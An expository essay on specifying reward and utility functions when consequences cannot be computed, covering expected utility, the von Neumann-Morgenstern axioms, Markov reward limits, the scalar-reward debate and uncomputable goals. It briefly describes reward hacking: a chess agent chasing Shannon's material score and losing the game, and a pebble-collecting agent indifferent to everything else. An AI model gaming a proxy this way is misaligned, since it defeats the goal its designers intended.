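# Specifying reward and utility functions when consequences cannot be fully computed

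## Utility, reward and four ways consequences escape calculation

In decision theory, economics and the study of artificial agents, a utility function assigns one number to each possible outcome of a choice, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A reward function assigns a number to each step of an agent's interaction with its surroundings, and the agent tries to maximize the expected total. Either function lets someone give an agent (a person, a firm or a machine) a goal without listing what to do in every situation. But using either function requires someone to work out what the agent's actions lead to and how good the results are, and often nobody can. This difficulty was already plain in the 1950s, when economists began to doubt that real people could perform the calculations that economic theories required and engineers began to plan chess-playing programs.

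### Outcomes, preferences and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her two possible acts are taking it and leaving it. The two states of the world, which she cannot control, are rain and no rain. An outcome is what results from an act in a state. Here, she can end up dry but encumbered, wet, or dry with her hands free.

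To prefer one option to another is to take it to be more desirable or more choiceworthy, a comparative attitude, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines it. The walker prefers being dry and free to being dry and encumbered, and prefers either to being wet. A utility function U puts numbers on this, say 10, 5 and 0. The expected utility of an act a is then the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if she performs the act:

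EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

If the chance of rain is 0.6, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since she ends up dry and encumbered either way. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

Now change the numbers to 8, 4 and 2. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the recommendation flips. The spacing explains why. On the first set of numbers, being dry and encumbered lies half of the way up from the worst outcome to the best; on the second, it lies a third of the way up. The walker does better with the umbrella exactly when that fraction exceeds the chance of a dry day, which is 0.4. So a designer who has ranked the outcomes from best to worst has not yet specified a goal for an agent that faces uncertainty. The designer must also settle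 how far apart the outcomes lie. (Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the spacing and every choice as they were.)

Theorists disagree about what the numbers in a utility function measure. Bentham and Mill took utility to be pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now treat it as a measure of preference, and the philosopher John Broome treats it as a measure of how good outcomes objectively are. On any of these views, a single correct number may not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing how much good there is in the lives of an ascetic monk and a happy libertine. There may be no answer, but a utility function still has to assign each life a number. It can do so without distortion only if the preferences satisfy certain axioms, including completeness, which requires that of any two options,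 one is at least as good as the other.

### Rewards, policies and value over time

The walker chooses once. Most agents choose again and again, and each choice affects what they can do next. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, describe this case in very general terms. At each step t the agent takes an action Aₜ and receives an observation Oₜ₊₁. The history Hₜ is the whole sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy, written π, is a rule that fixes the probability of each next action given the history:

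π(a | Hₜ) = the probability that the agent takes action a after history Hₜ.

One example is a program that exchanges text messages with a person. It opens by offering help, and the person asks how to replace a light bulb. A policy might then assign probability 0.9 to asking for the wattage.

The reward function r assigns a number to each step:

Rₜ₊₁ = r(Hₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ₊₁).

In the light-bulb conversation the designer could set the reward at 1 for the step at which the person reports that the lamp works, and at 0 for every other step. Lu and colleagues add up the rewards over a horizon of T steps, the horizon being the number of steps that count. Where an interaction has no natural end the plain sum may be infinite, and designers commonly discount: they multiply each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. Counting from the next reward onwards, the agent then maximises the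 expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps after the next reward counts as 8.1, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 10.

The value function gives the expected sum of future rewards from a given situation under a given policy:

V(h) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | history h, policy π].

In a game with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for everything else and no discounting, the value of a position is the probability of winning from it. A position that brings no reward may therefore have a very high value. The designer specifies the rewards, but the agent has to estimate the values, which depend on the rewards and everything that may happen afterwards. Most of the work of calculating consequences lies in estimating these values.

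Given a reward function and a fixed number of steps, adding up the rewards along each history yields a utility for that history. A utility function can also be converted into a reward function if the reward may depend on the entire history, as it may in the scheme of Lu and colleagues. The designer sets the reward to zero until the last step and then gives the full utility as the reward. If the reward at each step may depend only on the present situation, some utility functions cannot be expressed as rewards.

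### Judging outcomes and predicting them

Evaluating an action involves judging how good each outcome is and working out which outcome the action leads to. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), by the economist Herbert Simon, represents these two tasks separately. A pay-off function V(s) assigns a number to each outcome s, and a mapping assigns to each available action the set of outcomes that may follow from it. An agent can know how good the outcomes are without knowing which one an action will lead to. In Simon's extreme case, the agent knows the exact value of every outcome, but for all it knows any action might lead to any of them.

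Chess comes close to this. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, chose the game partly because its goal, checkmate, is sharply defined. Scoring a finished game takes no skill. From White's side, a win is +1, a draw is 0 and a loss is −1. Because chess involves no chance and both players can see the whole position, every position also has an exact value: +1 if White can force a win, −1 if Black can, and 0 if each side can hold the other to a draw. The procedure for finding this value is to list every legal line of play to its end, then work backwards, assuming that the player to move always picks the best continuation.

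Chess has too many lines of play to list, and "difficulty in chess is computational difficulty", as Simon and Schaeffer (1992) put it in *The game of chess*. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give roughly 10³ possibilities. Over a game of 40 such pairs, this comes to 10¹²⁰ lines of play. Shannon remarked that a machine working through one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though the division in fact gives about 10¹⁰⁶. Looking up the right move in a dictionary of positions is also impractical, since the dictionary would need about 10⁴³ entries. Programs now beat every human player by estimating and searching selectively. Nobody has completed the full calculation, and complete tables of perfect play stop at positions with seven pieces.

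The task can be feasible even when the number of possible games is large. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a player can write the pile sizes in binary, one above another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can win. This rule requires no search, and by 1950 a machine had been built that played Nim perfectly. Chess has no known shortcut like this, and Shannon doubted that anyone would find one.

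Shannon instead proposed an approximate score for unfinished positions. It counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. It then subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way. The king counts 200, so that nothing can outweigh its loss. Shannon called the smaller coefficients a rough estimate and warned against using the formula in the middle of an exchange. For example, just after White captures a queen, the score puts White a queen ahead even if Black is about to take one back. The player's goal is still checkmate, and the score is a guide for a player who cannot look far enough ahead to see it. An agent that pursued a high score for its own sake might collect pieces and lose the game. This would be a small case of reward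 hacking, which means scoring well on a stand-in for the goal in a way the designer did not want.

The consequences of public health policy are hard both to predict and to value. A ministry deciding whether to close schools during an epidemic needs to predict how the disease will spread, how parents will behave and how losing half a year of lessons will affect children decades later. Even if it knew all this, it would still have to weigh deaths among the old against schooling for the young. Health economists have a unit for part of this comparison, the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in full health as 1 and death as 0, so ten years at a quality of 0.8 count as 8. But people have to choose these quality ratings. Sighted people tend to rate a year of blindness very low, and a ministry that adopts their ratings treats a year of a blind person's life as worth less than a year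 of a sighted person's in otherwise equal health. Many people reject that conclusion for reasons that a better forecast of the epidemic would not address.

In other cases, people can estimate the consequences but find it hard to value them. Engineers can estimate how likely an earthquake is during school hours and how likely a given building is to collapse in one. Officials find it hard to put a monetary value on a child's life, and when they decline to do so, they tend to spend as if that value were lower than it is.

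### Four ways in which consequences escape calculation

Some utility functions are not computable, meaning that no program can output their value for every input, to any required precision, in finite time. Suppose an agent has to choose a computer program and start it, and the outcome has utility 1 if the program runs forever and 0 if it stops. This goal is simple to state and well defined, because every program either stops or runs forever. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and a faster machine does not change this. The agent can start the program and watch it. If the program stops, the utility is 0, but if it is still running after a year, the utility is still unknown because the program may stop later.

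Chess is a different case. A short program could play it perfectly and would eventually finish, but it would need too much computation to be practical. The difficulty is not specific to the eight-by-eight board, since mathematicians have proved that the time needed for perfect play on an n-by-n board grows exponentially with n. For problems like this, faster machines help a little and good approximations help a great deal. In practice, one must decide how much further calculation is worth the time it takes.

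Some outcomes escape calculation because nobody foresaw them, or because nobody can give them a well-founded probability. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Nobody listed damage to the ozone layer as a possible result until the 1970s, so no utility function over the listed results could have counted it. Simon made the general point that the classical theory of choice has no room for "unanticipated consequences" because it requires the exact nature of every outcome in advance. The problem is milder when every outcome is listed and only the probabilities are missing, because some rules of choice do not need probabilities, though they still cannot account for an unlisted outcome. Simon's max-min rule, for instance, picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad, so the walker would take her umbrella whatever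 the forecast.

Finally, an outcome may occur without the evaluator being able to observe or judge it. A parole board wants to know which prisoners will offend again after release, but it can count only rearrests, which miss unreported crimes. Sometimes the evaluator sees everything and still cannot tell good from bad, as when a client reads a contract drafted by a far more expert lawyer. In the scheme of Lu and colleagues, reward depends only on actions and observations, so two courses of events with the same actions and observations earn the same reward, even if their unobserved outcomes differ.

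These problems need different remedies. A faster computer shortens the search in chess but does not reveal unreported crime. More thorough reporting would help the parole board, but no amount of observation settles whether an arbitrary program will stop. For consequences that nobody has thought of, sensible measures include going slowly and keeping the option of turning back. Most real problems combine several of these difficulties. The ministry in the epidemic may have a model too expensive to run in full detail, a virus that may change in ways nobody has imagined, and harm to pupils that no survey will detect. If it treats all this as a shortage of computing power and buys more machines, it will still know no more about the harm to pupils.

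### Representing, computing and writing down

A designer can direct an agent by a single number only if the number exists, the agent can compute it or come close enough, and the designer can write it down. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee the others. The goal of chess can be written as a number in one line, but the agent cannot work out exactly which moves serve it. A utility that depends on whether the agent has started a program that never stops is just as easy to write down, but the agent cannot in general compute even the utility of the outcome. An experienced editor may choose between manuscripts so consistently that some utility function represents her choices, yet be unable to say what it is. And if neither a monk's life nor a libertine's is better, and the two are not equally good either, no single number represents the comparison, so there is nothing to write down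 or compute. When any of the three conditions fails, the designer has to find something else to give the agent.

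## When goals can be written as a single number

A utility function can represent an agent's goal only if the agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944. Computer scientists have since asked what further conditions the preferences must meet for the goal to be expressed as a reward at each step. Their answer matters for computation because a reward that depends only on the latest step takes much less work to calculate than one that depends on everything that has happened so far.

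### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If A and C are lotteries, then pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise. The agent compares lotteries by judging whether one is at least as good as another, and these judgements must satisfy four axioms:

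- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. (If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent.)
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every lottery C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
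- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then there is some p at which the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every pair of lotteries as the agent does. This function is unique except for its zero point and scale, which can be changed without affecting any of the agent's choices.

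An agent's utilities can be derived from its preferences between lotteries. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, the agent finds any outcome in between exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the worst. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. For example, if a walker is indifferent between being dry but encumbered and a fair coin toss between being dry with her hands free and being wet, then being dry but encumbered has a utility of 0.5. Independence allows her to replace any outcome inside a larger lottery with its equivalent lottery between the best and the worst. Every lottery then reduces to an overall chance of the best outcome, which is its expected utility.

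So the numbers describe preferences the agent already has. An agent can satisfy the axioms without calculating anything, and the theorem guarantees only that a utility function exists, not that any program can compute it.

Each axiom excludes some goals. Completeness excludes values that the agent cannot compare. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) mentions justice and mercy as a possible example. Transitivity excludes circular preferences. Continuity excludes absolute priorities. If a hospital puts any reduction in deaths above any saving of money, it cannot accept even the smallest added chance of a death to save a million pounds, so there is no break-even point.

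Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a limit on an average can violate independence. Independence requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. Suppose a delivery firm wants to deliver as many vanloads as possible while keeping its expected emissions within a permit. Plan X delivers 10 vanloads and exceeds the permit by one unit. Plan Y delivers 1 vanload and exactly meets the permit. The firm must prefer Y, because X breaks the limit. Plan Z delivers nothing and stays one unit under the permit. A coin toss between X and Z delivers 5 vanloads on average, while a coin toss between Y and Z delivers half a vanload, and both meet the permit on average. The firm therefore prefers the coin toss with X, even though it prefers Y to X. This violates independence, so no utility function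 represents the firm's goal.

### The reward hypothesis and a fifth axiom

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. If this reward hypothesis is true, a designer with a good enough reward-maximising agent could give it any goal by choosing the right reward. Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which goals the hypothesis holds for.

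One way to formalize a goal is as a preference ordering of lotteries over finite histories. A policy in a given environment produces such a lottery, so the ordering also ranks policies. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, the lottery it produces is always at least as good as the other's.

Given the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, some reward always exists. Write t for a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and h·t for the history h followed by t. The theorem supplies a utility u(h) for every history, and the reward for a step can simply be the change in utility that the step brings about:

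r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

The sum of these rewards is the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty one, because the intermediate terms cancel. But the reward for a step depends on everything that came before. In chess, a player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, so a program that sees only the current board cannot tell whether a move earns a draw. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing this kind of reward generally requires complete memory of the history, so a bounded agent, or a bounded observer who hands out the rewards, may be unable to do it. Someone must also evaluate u after every step, so the formula does not help a designer who cannot evaluate u.

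A Markov reward, by contrast, depends only on the latest step. To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal indifference. Write t·A for the lottery A with step t placed in front of every history. For each step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B, the agent is indifferent between these two mixtures:

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B and [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A.

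The weights let us state, using preferences alone, that placing t before A and B multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t). The simplest case is γ(t) = 1. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets a holiday or a week of filling in tax returns, and one of the two must begin with an hour's wait. The agent must then be indifferent between having the wait before the holiday and having it before the tax returns.

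The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ, each depending only on the step, such that the empty history has utility 0 and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

To prove this, let A be a single history h and B the empty history. The two mixtures in the axiom are equally good, so their expected utilities are equal. Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), where u(t) is r(t). Conversely, if the equation holds, then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every history h, and rearranging this gives the axiom.

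Applying the equation repeatedly turns the utility of a history into a sum of discounted rewards. If γ(t) is 1 at every step, the rewards are simply added. If it is always 0.9, this is ordinary discounting, and if it is 0 at some step, nothing after that step counts. Designers often pick a discount factor for convenience, but under the theorem the preferences determine γ, so changing it may change the goal.

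Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure for recovering the reward from preferences. It sorts short histories from worst to best and looks for break-even lotteries. It then finds the discount γ for each step by comparing taking the step twice with taking it once. If twice is worth 1.9 times as much as once, γ for that step is 0.9. For n pairs of observation and action, the running time grows roughly as n log n. This makes the procedure fast for a board game with a few hundred situations but impractical for a camera with just 100 black-and-white pixels, which has about 10³⁰ possible observations.

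### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Temporal indifference excludes goals in which an earlier step reverses the agent's preference between later ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions. One can picture it as a radio station that broadcasts one programme each morning (state s₀) and one each evening (state s₁), and can play either jazz (action a₁) or folk (action a₂). Evening follows morning whatever the station plays. The owner wants variety, so the acceptable policies are jazz in the morning and folk in the evening, or the reverse.

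Write V(12) for the value of playing jazz in the morning and folk in the evening, and similarly for the other three policies. Let d₀ be the expected number of mornings, with each one discounted for its delay, and let d₁ be the same for evenings. Since the music does not affect which state comes next, d₀ and d₁ are the same under all four policies. With a Markov reward R, the values are

V(11) = d₀R(s₀, a₁) + d₁R(s₁, a₁)

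V(12) = d₀R(s₀, a₁) + d₁R(s₁, a₂)

V(21) = d₀R(s₀, a₂) + d₁R(s₁, a₁)

V(22) = d₀R(s₀, a₂) + d₁R(s₁, a₂).

Adding the two middle lines gives the same four terms as adding the first and the last, so

V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22).

If the two acceptable policies tie for the highest value M, the other two values must add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M, and playing jazz all day is as good as alternating. Giving the acceptable policies different values does not help, because if both were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right. Abel and colleagues add that no change to the discount factor or to how one state leads to another solves the problem.

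The owner has an ordinary preference for variety. After a morning of jazz she prefers folk in the evening, and after a morning of folk she prefers jazz. A utility function over whole days can represent this by assigning 1 to a varied day and 0 to any other. But a Markov reward for the evening programme cannot depend on what played in the morning.

To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each setting and checked whether any reward made exactly the policies in each set best. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and failures became more frequent as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. The experiment shows that failures also occur outside specially built examples, but it does not give a failure rate for real goals,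 because random sets of policies are a poor sample of what people want.

The check is a linear program, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of its input. But that input may be very long if the designer ranks all policies. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies that assign one action to each state. Abel and colleagues also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who does not know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to specify a suitable reward.

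### Several objectives, risk and what the agent could do

If a designer only wants one particular policy to be best, and that policy picks one definite action in each state, there is always a reward that works. It can be 1 when the agent takes that action and 0 otherwise. But to write this reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, which is what the agent was supposed to calculate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including mediocre ones. They reason that an agent will rarely find the best policy in a complex problem, so the reward has to distinguish between the flawed policies it does find.

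Skalse and Abate examine three classes of task by this standard. In multi-objective tasks, the designer has several rewards R₁, …, Rₖ and a rule for trading them off. They prove that if any single Markov reward reproduces the resulting ranking, then a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ does too. Apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot capture many natural rules, such as judging each policy by its worst score, counting how many objectives reach a threshold, or maximising one objective only after another has reached a minimum. Nor can it capture a strict ranking of objectives, in which the second matters only to break ties on the first.

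The second class consists of risk-sensitive tasks. Most people would take a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth more on average. A utility function represents this caution by rising more and more slowly as the money increases. The same caution is harder to build into a reward. Skalse and Abate show that, with a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories the same way, then one total is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A designer therefore can't find a second Markov reward whose total is the logarithm or square root of the first's. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, and a Markov reward does not take that amount into account. The result covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. In an environment where many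 of these are impossible, a designer who knows the environment in detail may still find a suitable reward.

Bowling and colleagues describe a small case of the same problem. An agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The designer scores each policy by its mean total reward minus λ times the variance of that total. If the agent always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of its first reward, its total is always 1. The second policy is better when λ exceeds 2, but the agent must remember its first reward to follow it. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a failure of temporal indifference and fix it by including the first reward in the state. This makes the right policy best but does not reproduce the designer's whole ranking, because a penalty on variance also violates independence.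 With λ = 3, a certain total of 1 is better than an even chance of 1 or 2. But if a coin toss decides whether the agent gets its chosen option or a total of 10, the even chance of 1 or 2 becomes the better option.

Skalse and Abate call the remaining class modal tasks. An example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent can follow it without ever going back, as long as it avoids places from which it couldn't return. A designer who knows the environment can list those places and attach a penalty to each. But the list would be wrong in a building with different doors, and Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward expresses a modal task in every environment unless the modal part makes no real difference. Even in a known environment, the designer has to work out which places can be reached from which others, and this is impractical in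 a game like chess.

These tasks may still be learnable. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for strictly ranked objectives, constraints, risk and some modal tasks. These algorithms use something other than the sum of a single Markov reward.

### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward in a rich enough environment suffices to produce perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities that make up intelligence. For example, an agent that earned +1 for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. Silver and his co-authors also held that a single number could represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that methods built for several objectives solve special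 cases of the general problem.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is just a special case, a list of rewards with one entry. An agent that can handle lists can therefore handle a single number, but not the reverse. They also object that weighted sums miss some compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on safety and speed. With weights w and 1 − w, their weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced policy. A designer who cares only about averages loses nothing, since tossing a coin between the extreme policies gives an average of 5 on each objective. But a taxi firm that wants every journey to be both reasonably safe and reasonably quick needs the balanced policy.

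Vamplew and colleagues also draw on biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but it has produced animals with separate drives for food, water, warmth and company, and the weight of each drive changes with circumstances. Pain requires immediate action, whereas hunger can wait for hours. They add that keeping objectives separate lets an agent adapt quickly when priorities change and lets people see which trade-off led to a bad decision. Silver and colleagues could accept much of this, because an agent trained on one reward might develop several internal drives, as animals did. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that possibility but think building in separate objectives is more practical.

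The two sides are partly answering different questions. Some simple reward might produce an intelligent agent even if no reward expresses what its designer wants, as with the pebble collector. Vamplew and colleagues call that prospect dangerous, since an agent devoted to pebbles has no reason to protect anything else. As for expressing goals, they are right that a single number cannot capture strict priorities. But an agent with a list of rewards cannot choose an action until someone supplies a rule for trading them off, and a single reward can represent the resulting preferences unless they break one of the five axioms of Bowling and colleagues. Even when a single reward would suffice, a list may be easier to write, explain and revise.

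### What a richer state costs

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the state in these examples omits relevant information. If the radio station's state includes the last programme, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the new programme differs from it, and this Markov reward expresses the owner's goal. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. A state that includes only current requests doesn't determine whether a delivery earns the reward, but adding a record of unserved requests fixes this.

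A reward machine organises such records using a finite set of memory states and a rule for moving between them after each step. The reward depends on both the environment's state and the memory state. *Reward Machines* (2020) explains that such a reward may be non-Markov in the environment's states alone but is Markov in the combined states. There can be as many combined states as the number of environment states times the number of memory states, so the coffee robot's extra yes-or-no entry at most doubles the number of situations it has to learn about. But a robot that has to remember which of 20 rooms it has cleaned needs 2²⁰, or about a million, memory states. A reward machine cannot keep an unlimited count of visits to a place, because that would take infinitely many memory states.

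In the extreme case, where the state is the entire history, every goal that has a utility function also has a reward, given by r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h). But the number of histories grows exponentially with time. With 10 possible observations and 4 actions, there are 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, histories of ten steps. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as a reason to doubt that agents can reasonably be expected to learn from history-based rewards. In a continuing interaction, an agent that treats each history as a separate situation never meets the same one twice, so it cannot learn from repetition and has to generalise, which means deciding which parts of the past matter.

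Early methods for enlarging the state required complete knowledge of both the environment and the reward. The algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* instead let the agent learn from experience a small machine that tracks when rewards arrive. The designer could also keep a record of past events and give the agent only the reward. But an agent that does not take into account that its rewards depend on the past will act worse than it could, so it still needs that record in some form.

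A longer memory also helps only with goals that fail because the state omits something. It does not help the delivery firm with its emissions permit, the hospital with its absolute priority, or someone who cannot compare two values, because their preferences break the original four axioms. Those axioms apply to whole histories as well as to single outcomes.

### The case against reward and utility as pictures of human values

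Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that such failures are common in human life, and that a utility function is at best an approximation to what a person wants. They raise the familiar objection that a reward may have to depend on past events, as the reward for keeping a promise must depend on whether anyone made it. They also complain that researchers use "reward" for too many things, including what is good in itself, what is useful as a means, a signal in the brain and a description of a goal.

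A utility function over whole histories can express the wish to keep a promise, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find two problems with allowing such functions. First, the function can no longer be inferred from behaviour. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples better. But a function that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to every other explains her behaviour just as well, and it doesn't help predict what she will buy next.

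The other problem is that a utility function can be too hard to compute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who prefers road networks in which a travelling salesperson can visit every town within a certain total distance. Deciding whether a network has such a route is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. The person could therefore hold this preference and still be unable to tell which of two networks she prefers. Because human minds have limited resources, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider such functions implausible as descriptions of human preferences. Their argument is weaker against giving such a function to a machine, since a delivery firm may sensibly want the shortest route without being able to recognise it.

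Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection to completeness applies to both machines and people. They cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that people have gaps in their preferences. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may judge neither option better and still not regard them as equal. If a designer fits a utility function to her choices anyway, the function will contain an exchange rate between freedom and security that she never accepted.

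Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that preferences are the right place to start. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't explain why. People form preferences from reasons, using concepts such as helpfulness, honesty and beauty, and they have to work out how each concept applies. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, someone has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the act brought it closer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a human decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options under each concept separately, then weighs the results against each other where she can, and finally decides using a ranking that may leave some options uncompared. A model that keeps these stages separate is more likely to predict her view of an unfamiliar case, because it includes her reasons as well as her verdicts.

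They grant that reward and utility functions have the great practical advantage of being compact. A list of every comparison a person would make between possible futures could express anything, but it would be impossibly long and wouldn't help with cases missing from it. So they recommend representations that stay compact while expressing more, such as reward machines, lists of separate rewards, and utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers. They would confine learned rewards to narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For a general-purpose assistant, they would replace the user's preferences with standards for a good assistant, negotiated by the people affected. An assistant helping the would-be emigrant could then explain what each choice involves and leave the decision to her. A machine that has to act on its own cannot always leave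 the decision to a person, and if its ranking doesn't compare the available actions, it needs another rule for choosing one.

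## Utility functions that no program can evaluate

An agent's preferences can satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms even though no program can compute the utility function that represents them. Wanting something to happen eventually, with no deadline, is enough to cause this. Researchers disagree about whether to give up the goal, the requirement that a program be able to evaluate it, or the utility function itself.

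### Reductive utility

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a rational agent's beliefs are about worlds, which are complete physical descriptions of the universe. The agent's preferences assign each world a numerical utility that a program can compute. Given an infinite string of symbols describing the world and a margin of error ε, the program prints a fraction within ε of the world's utility and stops.

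Requiring a utility function to be computable is appealing because an agent that uses the function to choose actions has to be able to evaluate it. But the requirement is strong. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the function must include a procedure for finding beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Once the agent has a complete physical description of the world, it also cannot be uncertain about the world's value.

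Computability also restricts which goals an agent can have. A program that stops has read only finitely many symbols. If it stopped after reading the first n, it would have printed the same answer for any other world that begins with those n symbols. Both utilities lie within ε of that answer, so they differ by at most 2ε. A computable utility function is therefore continuous, which means that worlds that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. (The continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern is a different condition, which concerns the probabilities in lotteries.)

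In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) use a standard theorem to make this more precise for agents with finitely many possible observations and actions at each step. For any computable objective and any margin of error, a program can compute a horizon H such that nothing after step H changes the score by more than that margin. For example, if each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to a total discounted reward that can reach 10.

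### The button

Demski's main example is a button that the agent may press on any day. The utility is 10 if the agent ever presses the button and −10 otherwise. A world can be written as a string with one symbol per day, 0 for each day without a press and 1 for the day of the press. The string 0001… has utility 10, and an endless string of zeros has utility −10.

No program can compute this utility, even to within 1. If one could, then given endless zeros, it would have to stop after reading some number n of them and print a number between −11 and −9. Given a string with n zeros followed by a 1, it would read the same n zeros and print the same number, but the correct answer is 10.

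A program can still approximate the utility from below. It prints −10 each day until it reads a 1, and prints 10 from then on. These estimates never fall and always reach the right value eventually. But while the estimate is −10, nobody can tell whether it is final. For the opposite goal, that nobody should ever press the button, the same method approximates the utility from above.

The goal is coherent, because an agent that ranks lotteries by the chance that it ever presses the button satisfies all four axioms. The utility would be trivial to compute if we described each world with a single symbol, 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it never does, but the agent sees only one day at a time and never observes that symbol.

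This kind of goal is also hard to learn to achieve. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes a case that can be pictured as a gate with two levers. Each pull of one lever opens the gate with probability p, and each pull of the other jams it forever with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. An agent that keeps pulling the right lever is certain to open the gate eventually, but it cannot tell which lever is right until it sees the gate open or jam. In N practice pulls, it sees either event with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, the agent has about a 0.1% chance of learning anything from a thousand pulls, and if it learns nothing, it has to guess. For any number of practice pulls, there is a value of p small enough to make them almost useless.

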